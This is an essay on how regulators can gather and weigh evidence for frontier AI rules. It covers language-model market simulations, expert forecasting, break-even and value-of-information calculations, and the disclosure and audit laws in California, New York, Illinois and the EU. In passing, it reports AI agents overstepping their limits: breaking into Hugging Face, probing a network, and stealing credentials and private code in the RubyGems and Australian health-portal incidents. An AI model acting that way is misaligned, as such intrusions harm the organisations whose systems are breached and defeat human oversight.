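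These results support using a language model to guess whether people will react positively or negatively to a single change. They offer less support for using one to estimate the size of several effects and how they interact, which the simulation requires. The replication may also overstate the models' accuracy, since their training data could have included descriptions of the published experiments. Its subjects were individuals, whereas a hospital's decision to sell data involves lawyers, department heads and officials who may disagree.

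Zhang and Zhu's fieldwork provides a direct check on the language model, and the two disagree on one point. People in the industry told them that top hospitals want more money for the same data because they have more to lose from a scandal. In DeepSeek's answers, a hospital's rank had almost no effect on the price it would accept (0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.033 to 0.045). Zhang and Zhu dropped hospital rank from the hospital's side of the simulation. The interviews might be wrong, but it is odd to prefer a language model's answers to three years of fieldwork.

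The narrow interval is also misleading. It reflects how consistently DeepSeek answered, and asking more questions would narrow it further. The error that matters is how far DeepSeek's answers are from those of real hospital managers, which the interval does not measure.

Zhang and Zhu are probably right that a large survey of real companies and hospitals would be impractical, but they could have put the same 24 questions to some of the people they interviewed. Even 20 real answers to each question would show whether the language model gets the direction of the main effects right. A regulator studying AI developers could do the same with former employees and cloud customers. The regulator should also repeat the survey with models from several companies, because a language model may have learned its developer's view of AI regulation.

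### Matching the present market

Zhang and Zhu validated their simulation by comparing it with known facts about China's data market. Simulated trade was concentrated on the coast, took place mostly within regions and flowed through a few large hubs. About 3.58% of it went through official data exchanges, close to an outside estimate of less than 4%.

Some of these matches were nearly guaranteed, because Zhang and Zhu placed the buyers and sellers according to where real AI companies and hospitals are and made distance reduce the value of a deal. The match on exchanges is more impressive, since nothing so obvious in the set-up produces it. But it is a single figure, and other estimates they cite range from 2% to 5%.

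Even a perfect match with today's market would not show that the simulation can predict the effect of a new law. For example, two simulations could both reproduce the current number of sales, even if companies facing liability buy better security in one and stop buying data in the other. Hospitals bear the liability now, so the simulations' results would differ only once a new law shifted it to the companies.

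A better test would be to predict the effect of a change that has already happened. The United States, for example, extended direct liability to companies that handle medical data for hospitals, and the main rules took effect in 2013. Researchers could set up the simulation with information from before the change, record its predictions and then compare them with what happened. China's market differs from America's, so a failure would not be conclusive, but a success would be much better evidence than a map of coastal trade.

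### From data to compute and models

Zhang and Zhu's conclusion would not carry over to compute or frontier models without major changes to the simulation. Unlike a dataset, which many companies can use at once, a chip can do only one job at a time, so a simulation of compute would need limited capacity, waiting times and long contracts. It would also need a separate model of each of the few companies that own most of the chips, because the outcome may depend on what Microsoft or Google decides and not on a meaningful average, such as hundreds of simulated hospitals can produce.

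The argument that the buyer can prevent harm most cheaply may not hold in markets for models. A hospital loses control of its data once it has sent a copy, but a developer that offers a model over the internet keeps the weights, can watch for misuse and can cut a customer off. The developer will often be better placed than the customer to prevent harm. If it publishes the weights, most of that control passes to whoever downloads them. A useful simulation would have to treat the two kinds of release separately.

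The possible harm is also much larger. Zhang and Zhu assume that when buyers and sellers share liability, they bear the whole cost of any harm. But a start-up can't pay for a billion dollars of damage that its product helps someone cause, so liability gives it too little reason to be careful. A simulation would need to include bankruptcy and insurance, and to count the damage nobody can pay for.

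### A simulation whose makers disclaim prediction

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim for a simulation that is closer to frontier AI. The simulation contains six AI developers, an organisation that tests their models, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each developer's model has an ability level in each of six areas, including coding, safety and communication. During the 40 simulated months, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and their test scores affect which developers attract customers and funding.

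The simulation measures the gap between a model's score on a test and how satisfied the relevant customers are with the model. Dave and colleagues tested whether the gap shrinks when testers keep their questions and scoring weights private, so that developers can't prepare for them. It shrank for most tests but grew for a few. This gives a regulator that ties legal duties to test scores a reason to check whether secrecy improves each test.

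Dave and colleagues describe their simulation as a "hypothesis generator rather than a predictor." That description is right, because they built in part of the gap between test scores and what customers value. The simulated tests give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do, so a developer that pursues high scores will neglect some of what customers want. The simulation can show the effects of this mismatch under different testing rules, but it is not evidence that real tests have the same mismatch.

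Dave and colleagues also give language models a smaller role than Zhang and Zhu do. Language models make the decisions of developers, funders and the regulator in some runs, while fixed rules make them in others. Customers always follow fixed rules. Dave and colleagues draw their statistics from the fixed-rule runs, because they can repeat them many times. They use the language models mainly to examine the reasons behind decisions and to check whether the results are in the same direction. A pattern that appears in both kinds of run is not a quirk of one language model, although both kinds could share a mistaken assumption about the market.

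### Uses that a regulator can defend

The safest use of a model is to look for ways a draft rule could go wrong, because the model then only has to show that a problem is possible. An agency considering a safety floor for medical chatbots could cite Laufer and colleagues as a reason to consider a floor for developers too. It could then ask companies who does the safety work now. If the specialists already do nearly all of it, the developer has little safety work to cut and the danger is small.

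A model can also help an agency with a limited budget decide what to measure. If varying one input across its plausible range changes which of two rules performs better, that input is worth measuring through a survey or a reporting requirement. If the same rule performs better across the whole range, the agency can spend its money elsewhere. For this to be useful, the agency should publish the code and report results across many combinations of assumptions, including ones that opponents of the rule consider realistic.

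Laboratory markets can provide stronger evidence when the government will run the auction or permit system, because paid participants can test the actual procedure. They are weaker evidence of how large companies would respond to liability or a limit on training.

Using a simulated welfare gain to estimate a rule's benefits is much harder to defend. Nobody has shown that any of the AI models and simulations described here can predict how a real market responds to a change in the law. US courts let agencies rely on models, but the D.C. Circuit said in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983) that an agency must explain a model's assumptions and method and defend them if challenged. An agency that adopted buyer liability because of Zhang and Zhu's figure of 0.305 would have to explain why the formulas leave out safeguards and why DeepSeek's answers should be treated as a hospital's.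 It would do better to defend the rule with evidence that buyers can prevent harm, such as records of past data leaks and what it would have cost to stop them.

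## Expert forecasts and break-even calculations

Economic models and simulations often depend on a number that nobody has measured, such as the chance of a serious accident in a given year. A regulator can ask experts to estimate it. Alternatively, in a break-even analysis, the regulator calculates how high the chance would have to be for a proposed rule to be worth its cost, then judges whether the real chance is likely to be higher.

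### Asking experts in rounds

If a regulator puts a dozen experts in a room and asks for one number, the most senior or most confident person may decide the answer. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons. The organisers circulate the answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds in all. Sharing the reasons can correct a misunderstanding or spread a fact that only one expert knew. But people also tend to move towards the majority, so agreement in the last round doesn't show that the group is right.

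The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that scores experts before using their forecasts. The experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know, giving for each a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. A well-calibrated expert should capture about nine answers out of ten. An expert who captures four or fewer of ten is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tests. The organisers then give more weight to experts whose ranges are both reliable and narrow. For AI, they could use test questions about benchmark scores, but they can't test experts on how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe, because they have no known answers to compare against.

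Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, used the Delphi method to compare 11 kinds of measure that might motivate AI developers to reduce catastrophic risk. They questioned 24 US experts on AI technology and policy over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and they grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors worst.

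A regulator could easily read too much into this ranking. An expert may rate mandatory audits poorly because she thinks they would not work or because she thinks Congress would never pass them, and the second reason is not evidence about the effects of audits. The timing probably affected the ratings too. The panel met as President Trump returned to office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which may have made every federal measure look less feasible. It also finished more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that might have changed some experts' views of audits.

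The study is better evidence about which measures could be introduced soon with little resistance. Romanosky and colleagues suggest well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in models.

### Forecasters who underestimated AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, ran a larger exercise in 2022 with 80 experts on threats to humanity and 89 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups argued for months, with rewards for persuasive reasoning, but the gap barely narrowed.

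Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. On four questions about AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. The median expert expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

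This record is a good reason to distrust such panels when they predict that a dangerous ability is many years away. It doesn't settle the disagreement about extinction, because FRI found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risk.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't match such a team until after 2030, but a test suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already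 done so by April 2025.

These answers are unusually useful to a regulator because they estimate a policy's effect as well as the risk. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so 100,000 deaths would be a loss of about $1 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of that loss from 1.5% to 0.4% would be worth about $11 billion a year.

But the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is a guess about how a test score affects the risk from terrorists and careless laboratories, and it may be too high. In the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, about 95% of the novices with AI failed to complete the core tasks, and forecasters had expected far more to succeed. Panels may therefore underestimate how quickly models improve at tests and still overestimate what people can do with the models.

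### Probabilities with no past data

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known objection to expert forecasts of AI risk in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Forecasters estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction have only their own judgment, because there are neither past cases nor an accepted theory. By contrast, insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and a catalogue of orbits.

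Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a good record on ordinary questions fixes this, because scoring hardly penalises errors about very rare events. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a one in 10,000 chance, a forecaster who puts it at 1%, a hundred times too high, will nearly always get a penalty of just 0.0001. Saying 60% instead of 70% on an ordinary question about something that does happen adds 0.07 to the penalty, as much as 700 of those errors. Someone could therefore be among the world's best forecasters while overestimating every tiny risk a hundredfold.

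They also object on political grounds. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a number based on someone's intuition is not such a reason.

Governments cannot avoid judging the risk. An official who rejects a rule as too costly is acting as though the risk is below some level, even if she never writes that level down. Recognizing this doesn't make anybody's estimate more accurate, so it is more helpful to break the forecast into parts that researchers can study separately. For an AI-assisted epidemic, these might include how many people want to cause one, how many of them could do the laboratory work, and how much a model would help them. Trials and crime records can improve some of these numbers, although nobody can check how accurate the combined forecast is.

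The objection seems right about extinction, where experts' estimates differ too much and are too hard to test to justify a costly rule. It is weaker for harms such as hacking, because incidents are accumulating and forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible. To apply that advice, a regulator needs to know how large a risk would make each policy worthwhile, and a break-even calculation provides that figure.

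### Working backwards from the cost

Suppose a harm of size *H* has a probability *p* of happening in a given year, and a rule would avert a share *s* of it. The expected benefit of the rule is *p* × *s* × *H* a year. If the rule costs *C* a year, benefit and cost are equal when

*p* = *C* / (*s* × *H*)

This value of *p* is the break-even probability. If the real probability is higher, the rule is worth its cost.

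Suppose a hypothetical reporting duty costs $0.5 million a year and averts 1% of a $10 billion harm. It saves $100 million if the harm would otherwise have happened, so it breaks even if the annual chance of that harm is 0.5%. A delay to new models that costs $5 billion a year and averts 10% of a $1 trillion harm saves $100 billion, so it breaks even at an annual chance of 5%. Over ten years, these rates imply about a 5% and a 40% chance, respectively, of at least one such event. Someone could reasonably support the reporting duty and oppose the delay without changing their view of AI.

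These results depend heavily on the inputs:

| Rule | Annual cost | Harm | Share averted | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | $0.5 million | $10 billion | 1% | 0.5% |
| Reporting duty, less effective | $0.5 million | $10 billion | 0.1% | 5% |
| Delay | $5 billion | $1 trillion | 10% | 5% |
| Delay, less effective | $5 billion | $1 trillion | 1% | 50% |
| Delay, cheaper | $0.5 billion | $1 trillion | 10% | 0.5% |

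The $5 billion is close to a month of Anthropic's revenue, which is a loose upper bound on the company's losses from a one-month delay. If the true cost, including losses to users, is $500 million, the delay has the same break-even probability as the reporting duty.

Of the three inputs, the share of harm averted usually has the least evidence behind it. Some data exist on costs, and past disasters give a rough idea of harms, but almost nobody has measured how much harm an AI rule prevents. If the delay averts less than 0.5% of the harm, it can't break even, however likely the harm is. A reporting duty is even harder to assess because a report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, so most of its benefit comes from better decisions later.

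A calculation that counts only one harm can also make a rule look worse than it is. If the reporting duty would help prevent both hacking and epidemics, the regulator should add the two expected benefits before comparing the total with the cost.

### The 2024 Commerce proposal

The US Commerce Department nearly adopted a reporting duty of this kind. President Biden's 2023 executive order required it to collect information from the developers of the most powerful models, and in January 2024 its export control bureau, BIS, sent them a mandatory survey. In September, BIS proposed requiring regular reports.

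Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to report if it planned within six months to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or if it acquired or built a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast connections between its machines. The two thresholds are reasonably consistent, since a cluster just over the limit, running at 35% utilisation, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days.

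Companies would email BIS every quarter. BIS would reply by asking how they trained their models, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found, and the companies would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped all covered activity would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

BIS estimated that the survey would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year, but did not convert those hours into dollars. It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, since virtually no model then in use exceeded the training threshold. It did not quantify the benefits, which included knowing which models the defence industry could rely on and which dangerous abilities an enemy might exploit.

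Dividing 5,000 hours among 15 companies gives 333 hours each, or about two weeks of one person's work per quarter. CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, objected that this "vastly underestimates" the work. It asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. It also wanted a more secure channel than email, a clearer definition of training, and an exemption from freedom of information requests. The concern about email was reasonable, because a leak of details about how companies protect their weights could cost far more than the paperwork.

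CCIA said that its view rested on "industry experience" but gave no estimate of its own for the hours. Developers had already completed the January survey by then, and some of CCIA's members were probably among them. A simple record of the time they spent on it would have been better evidence than either side offered.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce did not adopt the rule. The revocation removed the instruction to write the rule but not the legal authority for it, which came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information about industries important to defence.

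### What would compliance have cost?

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2025) tried to check the official figure with language models. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours each company would need. He did the same for two sets of California privacy rules, one on risk assessments and one on automated decisions about people.

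| Hours per company | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce reporting rule, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |
| California risk assessments, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California risk assessments, later years | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| California automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |

Rinehart concludes that the language models consistently predicted much higher costs than the official sources. His results don't support this for the Commerce rule, where ChatGPT's figure was below the official one and Grok's was only 14% above it. ChatGPT's first-year estimate for automated decisions was also below the official one. The pattern is clearer in later years, when all three models' estimates of the work required were higher than those of California's economists.

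BIS gave only a total number of hours, so the 333-hour average is also not an official figure. It comes from dividing that total by 15 companies, which produces the lowest average that the BIS estimate allows. If the rule had covered five companies, the average would have been 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's answer. More importantly, nobody has compared the language models' answers with the time that real companies spend, so the difference between those answers and the government's estimate does not show which is wrong.

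Human estimates have a poor record as well. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, that found 76 of 200 official estimates of paperwork did not convert hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. These errors are a reason to doubt any single estimate, but they do not show that agencies always guess too low.

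The hourly rate affects the cost estimate almost as much as the number of hours. California's economists used a mixed rate of $56.40 an hour for risk assessments, but Rinehart found outside security consultants charging $148, which raises the first-year cost per business from $6,768 to $17,760. The number of companies matters even more. Some of Rinehart's totals for the California rules reach tens of billions of dollars over ten years because up to 52,326 businesses might have to comply, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a frontier AI rule that covers 15 companies.

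At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists allowed for lawyers, the 5,000 hours in the Commerce proposal would cost about $503,000 a year, almost exactly the cost of the reporting duty in the first break-even example. Keeping the assumption that the duty averts 1% of the harm, the competing cost estimates give:

| Source of the cost estimate | Total annual cost | Break-even, $10 billion harm | Break-even, $1 trillion harm |
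|---|---|---|---|
| BIS: 5,000 hours in all | $0.5 million | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Claude: 1,140 hours for each of 15 companies | $1.7 million | 1.7% | 0.017% |
| Highest dollar estimate: $815,500 for each of 15 companies | $12.2 million | 12% | 0.12% |

The highest estimate came from the chief executive of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so it deserves little weight. Even so, $12.2 million is less than two hours of Anthropic's revenue at its late-2026 rate. The dispute about hours could decide whether the rule was worthwhile if the harm were $10 billion, but it would hardly matter if the harm were $1 trillion. Both sides would have learned more by asking what BIS would do with the reports, since that determines whether 1% is a sensible guess.

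### From small incidents to 1% of GDP

RAND has applied similar reasoning to a wide range of AI disasters. RAND says its October 2025 study, by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger, explores when the benefits of preventing or responding to AI risks would justify the costs. Jackson later explained that the study used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to build scenarios with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more.

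For harms that may happen several times a year, the break-even formula gives a number of incidents instead of a probability. A $0.5 million reporting duty that averts 1% of the damage breaks even at five incidents a year if each costs $10 million, but at only one every 200 years if each costs $10 billion. An agency can eventually check its assumption about frequent small failures against an incident register, but it will have to rely on judgment for much longer if its concern is a rare disaster.

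The formula also works for a single payment. A $10 billion research programme is worth its cost against a $1 trillion disaster if it lowers the overall chance of that disaster by at least one percentage point. Judging whether research can do that requires evidence of its effectiveness, which a larger estimate of the danger doesn't provide.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones arrives at much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* because he considers a risk to everybody's life. He starts from the same $10 million value of a life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the US economy produces per person in a year (about $86,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works. His full model supports spending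 at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers, even when he places no value on future generations. In the United States that would be more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school.

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on effectiveness. Spending 1% of GDP for 20 years would cost about $17,200 per person, ignoring interest. At $10 million a life, it would have to lower each person's risk of death by about 0.17 percentage points to be worth that. If the risk from AI over those 20 years is 1%, the spending would have to remove about a sixth of it. If the risk is 3%, the AI experts' median in FRI's tournament, removing about 6% would be enough. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the spending would have to remove nearly half. (The tournament asked about the period to 2100, so the risk over 20 years should be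 lower and the required share higher.)

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, its timing and the effectiveness of spending. The best level of spending was slightly more than 8% of GDP overall, but Gilson reports that it was zero in about a third of the scenarios, because the risk was negligible or spending would not have reduced it. Since 8% would be far too much in those scenarios, a government would do better to begin with a smaller programme and find out whether the research works.

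The value of a life is another weak point. Economists derive it mostly from how much extra pay people want for jobs with slightly higher risks of death, often a few in 100,000. Jones applies it to risks hundreds of times larger. Nobody can pay more than they have, so willingness to pay probably stops rising in proportion to the risk at some point. But the estimate also leaves out future generations, which makes it lower than many philosophers would accept. His result is a strong argument that a small risk of extinction can justify serious spending, and current spending is far below 1% of GDP. It provides almost no support for any particular rule, because the model has to assume how a rule would affect the risk.

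### Benefits that an agency cannot price

US agencies follow a White House document called Circular A-4 when comparing the costs and benefits of major rules. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to withdraw a 2023 revision and restore the 2003 version. Under that version, an agency that can't quantify an important benefit should describe it, explain why it can't quantify it, and present whatever figures it has. It can then use a break-even analysis (also called a threshold analysis in the circular) to show how small the missing benefit could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. If a rule's economic effects exceed $1 billion a year, the agency should also present a formal analysis of the uncertainty.

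So a lack of data on benefits does not by itself prevent an agency from making its case, although some statutes, and the courts that apply them, require more. For a low-cost rule like the Commerce proposal, the agency could easily have produced a page of break-even figures, which would have made its reasoning easier to challenge. Justifying the $5 billion delay would take much more, because the agency would need evidence for the 10% effectiveness and 5% annual risk figures, and it currently has little evidence for either in the case of frontier AI.

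The order that restored the 2003 version also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules to remove for each new one, and it limits the total cost of new rules without counting their benefits. An AI rule that would save a hundred times its cost would still count against that limit. The order exempts rules on military and national security functions, which gives officials another reason to present an AI rule as a matter of national security.

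### When the worst case decides everything

Some economists and lawyers think that comparing costs and benefits breaks down for extreme risks. The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known version of this argument in 2009, about climate change. The difficulty appears when harms grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the size of an AI disaster makes it only five times less likely:

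| Size of disaster | Chance per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1% | $100 million |
| $100 billion | 0.2% | $200 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.04% | $400 million |
| $10 trillion | 0.008% | $800 million |

Each row adds twice as much as the one above it, so the total depends mostly on where the analyst stops, and the rows that matter most have the least evidence.

In the extreme case of extinction, the loss would be $80 quadrillion if each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million. A delay that cost $5 billion and averted 10% of that loss would break even if the annual probability of extinction were about one in 1.6 million. Almost nobody could show that the risk is lower than that, so nearly any rule would pass a break-even test.

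The same arithmetic can just as easily justify rejecting any rule. If the delay let a less careful developer take the lead and so raised the chance of extinction by one in 16 million, the expected loss from the added risk would equal the cost of the delay. No one can measure an increase or decrease that small.

Critics add that money is the wrong measure of a loss that would leave nobody alive to compensate. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis, such as the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, reply that governments will spend money on preventing some disasters and not others whatever method they use. Posner suggested dividing what a government spends to prevent a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, which gives the probability implied by the spending. This is a fair use of the arithmetic because it exposes an inconsistency without requiring anyone to know the true probability.

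A regulator can avoid much of the problem by stating the break-even probability separately for harms of different sizes and leaving extinction out of the main calculation. A reporting duty that costs $0.5 million a year may be worthwhile just for reducing the risk of a $10 billion cyberattack, so officials who disagree about extinction can still support it. A long halt to frontier training would cost far more, and its supporters would probably have to rely on the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy.

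## Rules that oblige firms to supply evidence

A strict rule that fails a break-even test today might pass it if the regulator knew more about the risk. A government can therefore reasonably reject the rule and still require companies to report the facts that would show whether the rule is worthwhile. Economists call the benefit of such facts the value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out, on average, with the facts than without them.

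### What a report is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that some danger from frontier models is real, in which case it will cause a loss of 100. (The units could be billions of dollars.) A strict rule would cost 20 and prevent the whole loss. Its expected value is

0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10,

so a regulator who knows nothing more should not adopt it.

Now suppose the regulator could find out for certain whether the danger is real before deciding. It would adopt the rule only if the danger was real, for a gain of 100 − 20 = 80, and otherwise do nothing. On average that is worth

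0.1 × 80 = 8.

Without the information, the regulator's best choice is to do nothing, which is worth 0, so the information is worth 8. A reporting duty that supplied it at a cost of 3 would produce a net gain of 5, even though the same danger does not justify the strict rule.

Real reports are less reliable. Let *s* be the chance that they raise an alarm if the danger is real, and *f* the chance that they raise one if it isn't. If the regulator adopts the rule whenever there is an alarm, the reports are worth

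0.1 × *s* × 80 − 0.9 × *f* × 20 = 8*s* − 18*f*

| Quality of the reports | Alarm if the danger is real (*s*) | Alarm if it isn't (*f*) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 8 |
| Fairly good | 80% | 10% | 4.6 |
| Companies conceal half of the bad news | 40% | 10% | 1.4 |
| Many false alarms | 80% | 40% | 0 |

A reporting duty that cost 3 would still be worthwhile if the reports were fairly good, but not if companies concealed half of the bad news. If false alarms are common, an alarm raises the chance that the danger is real from 10% to only 18%. The strict rule is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 20%, so the regulator would be right to ignore the alarm, and the reports would be worthless.

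Late reports are also worth less. If perfect information arrived after half the loss had happened, the rule could save only 50, and the information would be worth 0.1 × (50 − 20) = 3.

Information is worth most when the decision is close. If the danger has a 20% chance of being real, perfect information is worth 16. At 1% it is worth only 0.8, because the danger is unlikely. At 90% it is worth only 2, because the regulator should adopt the rule anyway, and the information would help only if it showed that the rule was unnecessary. Someone who is 90% sure that a danger is real therefore has little reason to accept a reporting duty in place of a limit.

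The example leaves out some benefits. The same reports can inform several decisions, and a company that must write down its risks may fix some of them. But the example also assumes that the regulator can adopt the strict rule once it learns the danger is real. If the regulator lacks the power or the will to do that, the information is worth nothing for this decision.

### Disclosure and audits in three states

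Governments can compel companies to supply evidence in several ways:

| Instrument | What it reveals | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: safety framework | How a large developer says it manages catastrophic risk | Everyone | Reviewed yearly, with major changes published within 30 days |
| SB 53: transparency report | A model's uses and restrictions, plus risk assessments from large developers | Everyone | When the model is released |
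| SB 53: internal-use summary | Catastrophic risk from models that a large developer uses itself | The state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) | Usually every three months |
| SB 53: incident report | "Critical safety incidents" | OES | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act: incident report | Safety incidents | The state's financial regulator | Within 72 hours, from 2027 |
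| Illinois's SB 315: audit | Whether a large developer complies | An independent auditor | Yearly, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act: request or evaluation | Documents, and the model itself | The European Commission | On demand, since August 2026 |
| US market study | Contracts and internal documents | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), with a report for the public | Over a year or so |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the law's duties, which centre on "catastrophic risk". This is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

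Developers can meet much of California's public disclosure duty with the system cards they already publish for new models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The bigger change is a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. Anthropic took in that much revenue in less than eight minutes, on average, in the third quarter of 2026, so fear of bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

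New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. It imposes broadly similar duties with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes it as the first law to require third-party audits of large frontier developers.

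SB 315 also tries to bring out what employees know by requiring large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, send monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern and send quarterly summaries to directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, and California's protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing California's protections. An engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice an agent probing a network, as could have happened at OpenAI, and the narrower definition gives that engineer less reason to report it.

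#### What an audit checks

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised, so it is useful only if the promise was meaningful. In Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an advocate of independent verification contrasts such audits with a "crash test of the products themselves", for which the government would decide how much risk is acceptable. The advocate works for Fathom, the organisation that developed this scheme, but the distinction is sound, because a developer with a vague framework could pass its audit every year while its models became more dangerous.

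Another weakness is that companies usually choose and pay their auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy with factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the normal system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

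This is some of the best evidence that an audit duty can both produce accurate information and reduce harm. It also suggests that who hires and checks the auditor matters more than whether a law requires an audit. AI auditors have a harder job than pollution inspectors with a meter, because there is no agreed instrument for measuring catastrophic risk. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, California created a registry of AI auditors in 2026, with standards for their independence, and a framework for auditing compliance with state law.

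### The power to ask follow-up questions

Besides imposing fixed reporting duties, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask developers questions that legislators did not anticipate. The Commission can demand documents from the developer of any general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer may have to provide access to the model through an interface or hand over source code.

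The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing a request or supplying misleading information. For a company with a turnover of $60 billion, the maximum would be $1.8 billion, so the EU's penalty is much harder to ignore than California's. But the Commission has to know enough to ask the right questions, and its power to evaluate models is most useful if it has staff or contractors who can test them.

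The AI Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The legal definition covers deaths, serious harm to health or property, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law. It does not clearly cover intrusions in which agents steal credentials and private code. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Uncertainty about what the law requires may be part of the reason. The institute favours a broader reading of the definition and stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

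#### Compelled market studies

In the United States, Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, giving them 45 days to respond. The staff report, published a year later, described terms that outsiders had mostly had to guess. The cloud companies had received rights to a share of revenue, to consultation and, in some cases, to exclusivity, and the developers had to spend a large part of their partner's investment on its cloud services.

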